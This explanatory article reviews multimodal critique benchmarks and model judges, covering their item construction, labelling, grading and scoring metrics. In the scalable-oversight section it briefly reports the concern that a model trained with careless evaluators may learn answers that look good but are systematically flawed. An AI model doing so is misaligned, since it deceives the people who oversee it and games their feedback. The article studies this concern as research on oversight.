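# Benchmarks of Multimodal Critique and the Reliability of Model Judges

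## What a critique benchmark tests and who plays which part

A critique benchmark is a set of test items that measures how well an AI model can evaluate another model's work. Each item pairs a task with a finished answer, which may contain mistakes. The model under test must find and explain the mistakes, produce a better answer, or say which of two answers is better. In a multimodal benchmark, the task includes a picture. The models involved are multimodal, meaning they accept images, and sometimes video or audio, along with text. They answer in text.

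A list of right answers is enough to mark an ordinary quiz about pictures, but written critiques have no single right form, so someone has to read each one and judge how good it is. Because there can be thousands of critiques, benchmark builders usually use another model to judge them. A score on a critique benchmark therefore depends on both the model that wrote the critiques and the model that marked them, and either can be wrong.

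### One item and the four models behind it

*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from more than 500 kinds of task, reproduces one item in full. The task is to name the brand whose logo appears in a picture and the country the company comes from. The instructions require the brand name without spaces or hyphens and include a worked example with the answer "RedBull", "Austria". The question's picture shows a Ferrari badge.

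The *answering model* is the model whose output is being critiqued. In one case, it described a car with a large Red Bull can on its roof and answered "Red Bull" and "Austria". It had probably described the picture from the worked example.

The *critic* is the model under test, here Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). It labelled the answer an error and wrote a long explanation under numbered headings. In the explanation, it cited the horse on a shield and the initials "SF", gave Ferrari and Italy as the right answer, and added that the space in "Red Bull" broke the formatting rule.

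Two other models took part, both from OpenAI. GPT-4o was the *annotating model*, which prepares the material for marking. Given the right answer, it labelled the response as wrong, rated its quality and wrote its own critique. GPT-4.1 was the *grader*, which scores the critics. It compared Qwen's critique with GPT-4o's and rated Qwen's slightly higher, partly for its finer detail, a preference that can become a bias towards long critiques. Neither critique traces the mistake to its most likely source, the worked example, and nothing in the grader's instructions would have led it to notice the omission.

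The prompts that Zeng and colleagues publish show what each model had to go on:

| Role | In the brand-logo item | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model | One of twelve open-weight models | Picture, question | The answer |
| Annotating model | GPT-4o | Picture, question, answer, right answer, scoring criteria | Right-or-wrong label, quality rating, critique, corrected answer |
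| Critic | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Picture, question, answer | Verdict and written critique |
| Grader | GPT-4.1 | Picture, question, answer, the critic's critique, GPT-4o's critique | Explanation and mark |

The critic works without the right answer, as a person supervising an unfamiliar task would. Its prompt includes an instruction to judge by the "ground truth answer (if have)", but no such answer. The prompt for the grader, GPT-4.1, also omits the right answer, as well as the scoring criteria. GPT-4.1 can see the picture, but its only description of what a good critique should contain comes from GPT-4o, so any mistake in that description becomes part of the grading standard.

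Researchers also use the broader word *judge* for any model that returns a verdict, score or preference in place of a person. Critics and graders are both judges in this sense. A grader is a judge that scores the critics in a benchmark.

### Reference answer, rubric and reference critique

Three kinds of material help with the marking, and they are easy to confuse because all of them serve as a standard.

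A *reference answer* is the answer that the benchmark treats as correct, here Ferrari and Italy. People usually write or check it. For open-ended tasks, such as describing a scene, it is one of many acceptable answers.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria. Some criteria in MM-CRITIC apply to every task: agreement with the reference answer, factual accuracy, grammar, readability, and usefulness. Others apply to only one type of task. For example, a plan has to be feasible in the real world, and a mathematical answer with a wrong result ranks higher if its reasoning is sound.

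A *reference critique* is the critique that the grader compares other critiques of the same answer with. GPT-4o's critique of the Red Bull answer is an example.

A mistaken reference answer makes a correct verdict count as wrong, and a vague rubric lets two annotators rate the same answer differently. A reference critique can be accurate but incomplete. GPT-4o's critique never mentions the horse or the initials, so a grader that treated it as complete might have given Qwen no credit for noticing them. It also matters who writes the reference critiques. GPT-4o wrote them in MM-CRITIC, while human experts reviewed and revised GPT-4's drafts in *CRITICEVAL*, a text-only benchmark (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

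### Three tasks and two forms of output

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) defined several critique tasks by their inputs and outputs, and later benchmarks fit the same scheme. Here, Q stands for the question, A for the answer and C for a critique.

*Detecting an error* takes Q and A and returns a yes or no on whether the answer contains a flaw. The written version takes the same input and returns C, a description of the flaw. Most benchmarks require both together, as MM-CRITIC does in the logo item.

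*Correcting an answer* returns a new A. Saunders and colleagues define two variants: direct refinement, in which the model receives only Q and A, and conditional refinement, in which it also receives C and has to act on it. MM-CRITIC uses direct refinement, but its prompt states that the answer is not good enough and asks for a better one, so the critic does not have to detect that anything is wrong. *VISCO*, a benchmark of visual reasoning (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), instead gives the model a critique written either by the model itself or by a person. Both papers call the task correction, but a good result in one setting does not imply a good result in the other.

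In *comparing two answers*, the critic receives Q and two answers and picks the better one. Shown the Red Bull answer next to one that read "Ferrari", "Italy", it should pick the Ferrari answer. It doesn't have to explain its choice, and it can choose correctly without identifying any specific error.

One more task in the scheme takes Q, A and C and returns whether the critique is valid and helpful, which is essentially the grader's job. Lan and colleagues include this task in their benchmark as "meta-feedback", so models are tested as graders too.

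A critic outputs either a verdict or number, such as "right", "seven out of ten" or "answer B", or written text. A short program can check a verdict against a label, but scoring text takes a person or a grader. Benchmark builders accept the extra work because a verdict alone can be right for the wrong reason. If a critic had objected only to the space in "Red Bull" and missed the Ferrari badge, its verdict of "Error" would still have counted as correct.

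Wu and colleagues close this gap by splitting an answer into steps. In the strictest part of their score, a critic gets credit for a faulty step only if it both calls the step wrong and explains the actual error. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a project in which people criticise machine-written video captions, sets three requirements for a good critique: it should contain nothing false, cover every error, and explain how to fix what it finds. Qwen's critique of the logo answer meets these requirements reasonably well, but the hypothetical complaint about the space falls far short of covering every error.

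### Why pictures make critique harder

The Red Bull answer reads as almost faultless without its picture. It describes a car carrying a Red Bull can with the brand name on it, and it correctly gives Austria as the brand's country of origin. These statements are consistent with each other. A critic who saw just the text could catch only the stray space, because the real error is a mismatch between the text and the image.

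A critic of text-only reasoning can usually find a mistake by rereading, since the premises are in the text. A multimodal critic must also identify each claim about the picture and check it against the picture. Wu and colleagues found that models had more trouble criticising visual perception than verbal reasoning. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, report a similar gap for models choosing between two answers, though part of it may come from how they selected the items. They kept only perception questions that a group of small models had all misjudged, but did not filter the reasoning questions this way.

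Model judges err partly because they perceive images poorly, but they can also misjudge answers about an image they perceive correctly. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar et al., 2026) describes a question that asks for the name of a park, given a photograph of a bench there. One answer gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on the bench. The other says, correctly, that the picture does not show the name. A model acting as judge chose the invented name, yet when asked the question directly, the same model replied that the name could not be determined from the image. As a judge, it favored the more informative answer over what it could see.

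### Critique and scalable oversight

Much of the interest in critique comes from the problem of scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Training on human feedback works only as far as people can tell good output from bad, and Saunders and colleagues warn that a model with careless evaluators may learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed. Critique is one proposed remedy, because checking a flaw is often easier than finding it. Someone who would never have spotted a bug in a long program may be able to confirm it once a critic points to the line. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics that helped people evaluate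 code but also reported bugs that did not exist. The method also remains largely experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Benchmarks are one way to learn whether critics are good enough for this purpose, but they need reference answers and so mostly cover work that people can already check.

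### How the benchmarks developed

The first critique benchmarks used only text. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* introduced one called CriticBench in October 2023. Four months later, Lin, Gou and colleagues gave the same name to a different benchmark in *CriticBench* (2024), so a result "on CriticBench" is ambiguous without authors or a date. The later CriticBench covers mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, code and algorithmic tasks, and compares how well a model answers a question, judges an answer to it and corrects that answer. It scores only the verdict in a critique. CriticEval, from the same month, added written critiques, reference critiques and a grader.

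When critique benchmarks expanded to images, they first tested judging. In February 2024, *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had multimodal models score single answers, choose between two, and rank batches, and compared the results with the judgments of human annotators. Two benchmarks of *reward models* followed. A reward model takes a prompt and one or more answers and scores or ranks the answers by human preferences such as accuracy and safety (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025, *Multimodal RewardBench*). Developers use the result as a training signal. Some reward models are built to output a number, while others are general models prompted to act as judges, which is why reward-model benchmarks belong in this history. VL-RewardBench (November 2024) and Multimodal RewardBench (February 2025) both consist of answer pairs with one answer marked as better, so they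 test only comparison.

In December 2024, VISCO introduced a dedicated test of written critiques of visual answers. Human annotators labelled every reasoning step and explained each faulty one. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) also lists VLRMBench, a reward-model benchmark that includes critiques of errors alongside judgments of steps and whole answers. In November 2025, Zeng and colleagues published MM-CRITIC, which combines detection, correction and comparison in one multimodal suite. Its grading method closely resembles CriticEval's. Both give the reference critique a fixed score and grade other critiques relative to it.

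By 2026 much of the attention had shifted to the judges themselves, which matters for critique benchmarks because the grader in a multimodal benchmark is usually the same kind of judge. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) is a benchmark of biases specific to multimodal judges; one of its tests adds an unnecessary picture to a text-only item. Zou and colleagues showed that the park-bench mistake is part of a wider tendency to favour the more informative answer. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents cases where judges gave high scores to fluent answers that miscounted objects or got colours wrong, and proposes a judge trained to avoid this.

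The most recent of these studies, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), varies only the explanation given with an answer and keeps the picture, question and answer the same. Ordinary explanations, not specially written to persuade, made most of the judges tested more likely to accept wrong answers.

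## Collecting answers to critique and labelling their errors

To build a critique benchmark, researchers need a set of answers, some of them wrong, and reliable labels for which are wrong and where the errors occur. They have to decide which tasks to use, which models should answer them, whether to collect errors that models make on their own or plant them, whether to label whole answers or single steps, and who assigns the labels. Each decision limits what researchers can conclude from the scores.

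MM-CRITIC and VISCO both collect models' ordinary mistakes but label them very differently. Two other benchmarks use planted flaws. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) inserts one error into each piece of reasoning, while *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) plants flaws in the questions and leaves the answers unchanged.

| | MM-CRITIC | VISCO | MMErroR | MMPCBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
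| Released | November 2025 | December 2024 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Source of the flaws | Mistakes of 12 small models | Mistakes of 7 models, including GPT-4o | GPT-5, on instruction | Rewriting by three models, edits to images |
| Size | 4,471 answers | 1,645 answers, 5,604 steps | 1,997 reasoning chains | 3,146 questions |
| What the label covers | Whole answer | Each step and the final answer | Type of the one error | Type of flaw in the question |
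| Who decides the label | GPT-4o, given the reference answer | Three trained annotators | GPT-5, then human experts | The rewriting models, then other models and people |
| Items without a flaw | Yes | Yes | None | 639, in a side test |

### Choosing the tasks

Builders usually borrow questions from existing benchmarks because these come with reference answers. All of MM-CRITIC's questions come from *MEGA-Bench* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024), for which 16 annotators, all graduate students or more senior, wrote or adapted 505 tasks with about 8,200 examples. Each task is a kind of problem with its own instructions, such as the brand-logo task. The team also ran three commercial models on the tasks. Annotators had to revise any task on which the models scored almost full marks. When the models scored almost zero, reviewers looked for faulty reference answers or instructions, and removed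 the task if those were to blame.

A program can check the answers to 440 of the tasks, and the other 65 are open-ended. Zeng and colleagues drew two instances from every task, which gave them 880 closed questions and 130 open ones. They also formed single-image subsets of both groups, with 546 and 84 instances, for a total of 1,640. Since the first 1,010 instances cover all 505 tasks, the single-image subsets add no new kinds of problem. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains why critics score similarly on the matching subsets, so the similarity should not count as independent confirmation of a result.

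The benchmark covers many tasks but has only two instances of each, so a critic's results are informative only when totalled over many tasks, and those totals depend on the mix of tasks. Of the 4,471 answers, 1,218 concern perception and 1,000 knowledge, together about half. Planning has 607, information extraction 584, mathematics 368, science 303, coding 276, and a type called "metric" 115. This mix comes from MEGA-Bench, which gives the most room to perception, knowledge and information extraction because of how its builders saw people using such models. For someone who wants a critic for code, the coding results are more relevant than the overall total, but they rest on few answers.

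Wu and colleagues drew VISCO's questions from 18 existing datasets and sorted them into eight tasks. Each task tests either reasoning, such as mathematics and science, or perception, such as counting objects or reading text in a picture. The range is narrower than MM-CRITIC's, but separating the two categories lets readers see whether a critic has more trouble with perception or with reasoning.

Borrowed questions can also be defective. While collecting sound questions for MMPCBench, Li and colleagues found that some source items marked as correct contained ambiguities or contradictions, so they kept an item only if both validators approved it. Without such checks, a critic would lose a point for objecting to an answer because the question makes no sense.

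### Choosing the answering models

The twelve answering models in MM-CRITIC are open-weight and small, with roughly 3 to 26 billion parameters. They include three sizes of InternVL2.5, two of Qwen2.5-VL, and older models such as LLaVA-1.5. Zeng and colleagues wanted answers of varying quality, and a mixed group of small models provides them. Twelve models answering 1,640 instances could have given 19,680 answers, but the benchmark contains fewer than a quarter of that, and Zeng and colleagues do not explain how they picked them. Three of the answering models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-11B and Pixtral-12B, are also critics, so they may sometimes critique their own answers.

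The strength of the answering models matters because weak models make mistakes that are easier to catch. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) showed this with text-only problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Fifteen models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, solved the problems. Each model then judged solutions by all fifteen without seeing the reference answers. The stronger the model that wrote a wrong solution, the less often the judges rejected it. This is likely because wrong solutions from weak models more often contradict themselves or contain obvious slips.

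Judges accepted correct solutions more readily on easy problems, but difficulty made no consistent difference to how often they caught wrong ones. Benchmark builders can therefore raise a critic's detection rate by choosing weaker models to write the answers, and make it reject more correct answers by choosing harder questions, even though the critic itself hasn't changed.

MM-CRITIC's critics include Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were much stronger than any of the answering models. A high critique accuracy (the share of answers that a critic correctly calls right or wrong) therefore shows that such a critic can check the work of small models. It does not show that the critic would catch mistakes by a model as strong as itself, which is harder and matters more for oversight. VISCO comes a little closer to testing this, since GPT-4o is one of its seven answering models, but the other six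 are InternVL2 and LLaVA models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. A benchmark meant to inform oversight should include answers from models at least as strong as the critics and report scores separately for each answering model.

### Natural and planted errors

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of how well systems detect hallucinations, sorts errors by origin. *Natural* errors arise when a model attempts a task in the ordinary way. *Semi-natural* errors are also the model's own, but the benchmark's builder provokes them, for example by withholding a text the model needs. *Synthetic* errors, also called planted errors, are ones the builder inserts. The errors in MM-CRITIC and VISCO are natural, except in one side test in VISCO.

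That side test shows why planting errors is useful. Wu and colleagues had a language model insert an error into the middle sentence of a correct piece of reasoning. The other sentences were still correct, so any objection to them was a false alarm. The critics objected to many of the sentences after the error, apparently treating whatever follows a mistake as wrong too. Natural errors would have made this harder to measure, because a real mistake often does make the next step wrong.

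Shi and colleagues built the whole of MMErroR by planting. They took questions from five established benchmarks of visual reasoning and gave each a rough difficulty score, based on features such as negations, numbers and comparisons in the wording. They then drew 10,000 questions, mostly from the harder end. GPT-5 received the picture, the question and the right answer. It had to write a confident chain of reasoning that contained exactly one error and led to a wrong answer, without hinting that the error was deliberate. It also had to choose one of four types of error:

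- a *visual perception error*, such as reading "1.0" on a label as "10";
- a *reasoning error*, such as adding correctly read numbers wrongly;
- a *question comprehension error*, such as answering about Bob when the question is about Alice;
- a *knowledge deployment error*, such as applying the wrong formula.

Twenty experts, six of them professors, then checked the chains in three rounds over 23 days. They discarded any chain that was incoherent, had the wrong type label, or contained an error that could plausibly belong to more than one type. The first round removed about 61 percent of the chains, and 3,148 were left after the third. Linguistics experts then scored the remaining chains for qualities such as coherence and how easily a reader could locate the error, which cut the set to 1,997. The experts rejected only 2.8 percent of chains in the third round, which Shi and colleagues cite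 as evidence of 97 percent agreement. That figure overstates agreement because those chains had already passed two rounds. Their pilot study of 300 chains gives a better estimate, a Cohen's kappa of about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

A critic has to name the type of error, and each chain has only one defensible label, so the diagnosis can be scored clearly. But the filtering also removed cases with several errors or an unclear cause, which are common in real work. The mix of errors is artificial too. Knowledge errors make up 44 percent of the set and reasoning errors 12 percent, which reflects what GPT-5 wrote and what the experts accepted. Real models may fail in quite different proportions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which plants 100 errors in research papers, has the same problem. Nobody knows how often each kind of error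 occurs in real papers, and the kinds that reviewing systems miss may be the common ones.

MMErroR also has no correct chains, so it cannot measure how often a critic flags errors in good reasoning. In one of its two tests, the critic must first decide whether there is an error, and the right answer is always yes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and give credit only if the critic also names the right error type. They fairly describe the test as a stress test of sensitivity.

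Planted errors also appear easier to find than natural ones, although the evidence comes from text and code. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tests models as reviewers of hardware designs written in code. On the same designs, twelve models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. The planted bugs changed a single visible symbol, while the real ones were in code that a model had written to look right. The models rejected correct code at nearly the same rate in both cases, 22 and 21 percent.

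A larger gap appears in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a study of software that turns questions into database queries. Its checks stopped 70 to 100 percent of planted errors, depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7 percent of the model's own wrong answers. Part of this gap is spurious, because the checks also stopped about a third to two-fifths of the answers labelled correct before any error was planted in them. The study recommends reporting the two rates side by side.

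MMErroR may suffer less from this problem than the hardware benchmark, because GPT-5 wrote each chain around its error and the critic cannot just look for one altered word. But a model that knows the right answer and is told to answer incorrectly may make different errors from one trying to answer correctly. Shi and colleagues also warn that the chains may carry GPT-5's habits of style and error. Until someone compares planted and natural errors on the same pictures, a score on MMErroR is best read as an optimistic estimate of how well a critic would diagnose natural errors.

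### Flawed questions

In all the tests so far, the critic is told to evaluate an answer. MMPCBench instead gives the model a flawed question, such as a request to name a structure at the base of the skull with a geometric diagram attached. The model should detect the problem without being prompted to look for one, then correct it, ask for clarification or decline to answer.

Li and colleagues took questions from existing benchmarks in nine subjects and introduced four main types of flaw, with twelve subtypes:

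| Type of flaw | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expression error | 584 | The wording is too vague to settle what the user wants |
| Premise contradiction | 862 | The text contradicts the picture, or two pictures contradict each other |
| Missing premise | 1,405 | The picture is absent, irrelevant or partly unreadable |
| Beyond capability | 295 | The question asks about an unknowable future |

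Three models, mainly GPT-5.1, introduced the flaws in some questions by rewriting their text. To make contradictory pictures, one model described a change to the original image and an image generator produced the altered copy. To make unreadable pictures, a program found the regions with the most important edges and blurred, pixelated or warped 20 to 30 percent of them in the mildest version and 70 to 80 percent in the most severe. Other questions had their picture or text removed, or were given a picture from another subject.

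This produced about 12,000 candidates. The two models that had not created a candidate checked that its flaw matched its label and that the question had become unanswerable. Of the candidates, 4,832 passed, and human annotators then cut these to 3,146. Two people reviewed each question, with a third to settle disagreements, and their kappa was 0.85.

The main set again has no sound items, but Li and colleagues added a side test of 639 pairs, each with a flawed question and its sound original. Seven models raised unfounded objections to the sound questions at rates from about 1 percent to 22 percent. A ranking based only on flawed questions would have hidden that difference and favoured the models that object most. Li and colleagues also made 50 questions with two flaws each, which begins to address the restriction to single errors that MMErroR shares.

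MMPCBench measures whether a model criticises without being asked. A model could do this well and still be poor at finding a subtle error in someone else's answer, or the reverse, so MMPCBench complements the other three benchmarks but cannot replace them.

### Whole answers or single steps

MM-CRITIC labels only the whole answer. To get the separate steps that VISCO labels, Wu and colleagues asked the answering models to reason in at most five sentences before giving a final answer. They discarded longer responses and treated each sentence as a step.

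One example asks for the centre of symmetry of a graphed function, which is the point (0, 0). The model correctly explained what a centre of symmetry is, then wrote that the graph appeared to be symmetric around (2, 0) and that points on either side confirmed this. A label for the whole answer records only that it is wrong, whereas step labels can show that the explanation was correct and the first error was in reading the graph.

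The counts in VISCO show how much a single label per answer leaves out. Of the 1,645 answers, 502 have a wrong final answer, but 667 of the 1,713 steps in those answers are correct. Another 179 answers, about one in six of those with a correct final answer, contain at least one faulty step. A label based on the final answer would mark these 179 as correct, so a critic that noticed the faulty step and called the answer wrong would lose a point.

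Labelling each step takes far more work and restricts the benchmark to short reasoning. Wu and colleagues give the five-step cap as their main limitation. Many current models reason at much greater length and abandon false starts along the way, and it is less clear how to label an abandoned step correctly.

### Who assigns the labels

In VISCO, a program first compared each final answer with the reference answer. Annotators then searched the answers with correct results for faulty reasoning. Three computer science students with experience in AI labelled the steps of the 681 answers found to have a wrong result or faulty reasoning. They trained on 30 examples that are not in the final dataset, and met after every 50 answers to settle disagreements. Before these discussions, their kappa was about 0.65, which counts as substantial agreement but also shows that trained people often differ over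 whether a step is wrong. The search found no faulty reasoning in the other 964 answers, and their steps were not labelled individually. If the search missed a subtle error, that step counts as correct in the benchmark.

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce all of MM-CRITIC's labels. GPT-4o was given the reference answer, which made labelling much easier than judging unaided, especially for closed questions, where it mostly had to compare two short answers. Answers to closed questions make up 3,902 of the 4,471, and MEGA-Bench already had programs for scoring them. Running those programs would have shown how often GPT-4o mislabels them, but Zeng and colleagues report no such comparison.

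The effect of labelling mistakes on a score is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and that a critic's own mistakes have no connection with the labeller's. A critic whose true accuracy is *a* will then have a measured accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

With 5 percent of the labels wrong, a critic that is right 90 percent of the time will score 86 percent. If the critic tends to make the same mistakes as the labeller, it will score higher, because the benchmark counts the shared mistakes as correct. GPT-4o is also one of the critics in MM-CRITIC, so its critique accuracy measures how often its judgments without the reference answer match the labels it gave with the reference answer.

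Faulty labels can produce false findings. *RTLReviewBench* uses simulation to determine whether a piece of hardware code is faulty. Before its builders audited the simulations, most models seemed to miss 30 to 50 percent of one group of bugs, partly because some of the labels were wrong.

Two of MM-CRITIC's published examples raise doubts about GPT-4o's annotations. In one, the task is to mark the eyes, nose and mouth corners on a photograph of a face. The answering model stated that it had no image and would use "a hypothetical example", then made up coordinates. GPT-4o gave this answer 6 out of 10. In the other, the task is to decide whether some Python code runs. GPT-4o wrote that the code fails on line 4, while the critic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote that it runs but prints the wrong format. The programmer's question in the screenshot is about badly formatted output, so Claude is probably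 right. Zeng and colleagues do not print the reference answer, so the mistake could have come from that answer or from GPT-4o. The answering model had blamed line 1, which is wrong either way, so the right-or-wrong label is still correct, but GPT-4o's explanation is doubtful.

Zeng and colleagues list their reliance on a single annotating model as a limitation. They also tested for bias by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write new reference critiques for a smaller set of answers. The average critique accuracies they report for this test are identical to the original ones, which suggests they did not redo the right-or-wrong labels. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether those labels are correct.

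The quality ratings are also grouped inconsistently. Zeng and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to rate low-quality answers 0 to 3, medium-quality answers 4 to 7 and high-quality answers 8 to 9, and to reserve 10 for correct responses. Their analysis instead counts 0 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. An answer that GPT-4o rated 4, meaning medium quality, therefore becomes a low-quality answer in the results. The top group also mixes fully correct answers, rated 10, with answers rated 8 or 9, which the prompt describes only as high quality.

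Two of the benchmark's three tasks draw their material from these groups. The correction test uses 280 answers of low or medium quality, 35 from each task type. The comparison test pairs answers from different groups: 208 pairs of low and medium, 201 of low and high, and 76 of medium and high. None of the medium-high pairs are in mathematics, and one is in planning. The two answers in a pair may differ by a single point, such as a 4 and a 5, which would be in the same group under the prompt's grouping. The finding that medium-quality answers receive the weakest critiques also relies on these groups. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many answers scored exactly 4, so a reader cannot tell how much their choice of boundary affects that finding.

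## Testing whether a critic can find the error

Once every answer has a label, a builder can test detection by comparing the critic's verdicts with the labels. The simplest score is *critique accuracy*, the share of verdicts that match. Zeng and colleagues define it for MM-CRITIC as

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*ŷᵢ* = *yᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of answers, *ŷᵢ* is the critic's verdict on answer *i*, *yᵢ* is the label, and *I* is 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not.

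### Why accuracy can mislead

Accuracy is hard to interpret when most of the labels are the same. In VISCO, 1,143 of the 1,645 answers have a correct final result and 502 have a wrong one. A critic that called every answer correct would score 69.5 percent without finding any errors. A critic that caught 70 percent of the wrong answers and accepted 70 percent of the right ones would be useful, but it would score 70.0 percent, only half a point higher.

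Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring how well critics find errors. They treat "incorrect" as the positive class, the thing to be found, much as a medical test treats a disease. *Precision* is the share of answers the critic called incorrect that really are incorrect. *Recall* is the share of incorrect answers that the critic caught. *F1* combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

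F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, and it depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. The critic that accepts everything would have an F1 of 82 percent with "correct" as the positive class, but it has an F1 of zero with "incorrect" as the positive class.

Four imaginary critics show how the measures behave on VISCO's final answers. All figures are percentages.

| Critic | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
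|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every answer correct | 69.5 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50.0 | 30.5 | 50 | 37.9 |
| Calls every answer incorrect | 30.5 | 30.5 | 100 | 46.8 |
| Catches 70% of wrong answers, accepts 70% of right ones | 70.0 | 50.6 | 70 | 58.7 |

F1 separates a useful critic from one that accepts every answer, but it can also reward indiscriminate rejection. A critic that rejects every answer scores nine points higher in F1 than a coin toss, although it can't tell a good answer from a bad one either. An F1 in the forties on this set may therefore reflect only a tendency to reject answers.

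F1 also depends on how common errors are. If half the answers were wrong, the critic in the last row would have an F1 of 70 instead of 58.7 without having changed. So F1 scores are not comparable between benchmarks with different shares of wrong answers.

A benchmark builder can avoid both problems by reporting two rates: the share of wrong answers the critic rejects and the share of right answers it accepts. Neither rate depends on the proportion of right and wrong answers in the benchmark. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), which tests multimodal models as checkers of software agents' work, reports both, as true negative and true positive rates. It also uses an agent that succeeds about half the time, and warns that weak agents' failures are trivial to spot and inflate a checker's score.

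### Critique accuracy in MM-CRITIC

MM-CRITIC uses plain accuracy. Zeng and colleagues tested 18 critics on the 4,471 answers:

| Critic | Parameters (billions) | Critique accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | undisclosed | 0.900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72 | 0.834 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | undisclosed | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 0.830 |
| Pixtral Large | 124 | 0.830 |
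| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 32 | 0.829 |
| GPT-4o mini | undisclosed | 0.821 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | undisclosed | 0.818 |
| Grok 2 Vision | undisclosed | 0.806 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 0.777 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 (17 active) | 0.768 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 (17 active) | 0.768 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11 | 0.734 |
| Pixtral-12B | 12 | 0.695 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.546 |

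Zeng and colleagues do not report what share of the answers GPT-4o labelled correct, so readers cannot work out what a critic would score by always giving the same verdict. The answering models were small and the tasks were hard, so most of the answers may well be wrong. If three-quarters of the labels were "Error", a critic that rejected every answer would score 0.75 and beat four of the critics in the table. With evenly split labels, even Gemma-3-4B would do slightly better than chance.

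The results by task type are uncertain for the same reason. On the largest group of closed questions, most of the bigger critics judge over 90 percent of planning answers correctly, against 59 to 78 percent for the "metric" type. Mistakes in plans may be easy to see. Alternatively, small models may almost never produce a correct plan, in which case a critic that leans towards "Error" would do well on planning without much insight. The counts of correct and wrong answers for each task type would help decide between these explanations.

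Many of the differences between critics are also too small to support a ranking. Seven critics score between 0.818 and 0.834, and each score would have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way even if all 4,471 answers were independent. The real margin is wider because several answers often share a question. The published figures also contain some errors. o4-mini's overall score is listed as 0.900, but the average of its four subset scores, weighted by size, is 0.895. One cell lists an impossible accuracy of −0.429 for GPT-4o mini.

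### Does detection improve with size?

Zeng and colleagues find a *scaling law*, by which they mean that accuracy rises consistently with the number of parameters within a family of models. They also suggest that about 30 billion parameters may be a threshold for effective critique.

The Gemma-3 family fits the first claim, with accuracy rising from 0.546 to 0.742 to 0.783 as the models grow. The Qwen2.5-VL family fits it only up to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rises from 0.777 at 7 billion to 0.829 at 32 billion, but more than doubling the size from there adds half a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

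The Llama 4 models do not fit this pattern. Maverick has almost four times as many parameters as Scout, yet they have the same overall accuracy, and Scout does better on the largest subset. The closed models do not resolve the question because their makers do not publish their sizes. Zeng and colleagues estimated the sizes for their scaling plot and say that only the order within a family is known. Even within families, the evidence is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o mini matches GPT-4o on both sets of closed questions.

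The evidence for a threshold is weaker. The Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral models above the proposed threshold score clearly higher than those below it, but the rise could have come anywhere between 7 and 32 billion parameters for Qwen2.5-VL, and between 12 and 124 billion for Pixtral. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also scores higher than Maverick, which Zeng and colleagues place in the group above 30 billion. They place Scout in the group below, although both Maverick and Scout use 17 billion parameters per token and contain far more than 30 billion in total, so they belong in the same group on either count. The written critiques do show a sharper difference between small and large models, but their scores depend on the grader.

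Zeng and colleagues also treat the scaling pattern as indirect evidence that their evaluation is reliable, but this evidence is weak because larger models are better at most tasks. Accuracy would probably rise with size even if many labels were wrong or the test mostly measured the ability to answer the questions. How a model was trained to reason may matter as much as its size. The two most accurate critics, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reason at length before answering.

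### Scoring answers, steps and explanations in VISCO

VISCO labels individual steps and includes human explanations of the faulty ones, so Wu and colleagues can calculate F1 at three levels. *Answer F1* measures whether the critic spots wrong final answers. *Step F1* measures whether it spots faulty steps. *Explanation F1* counts a faulty step as found only if the critic's explanation also matches the human one, as judged by another model.

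The overall score, *VISCore*, is the geometric mean of the three:

VISCore = (answer F1 × step F1 × explanation F1)^(1/3).

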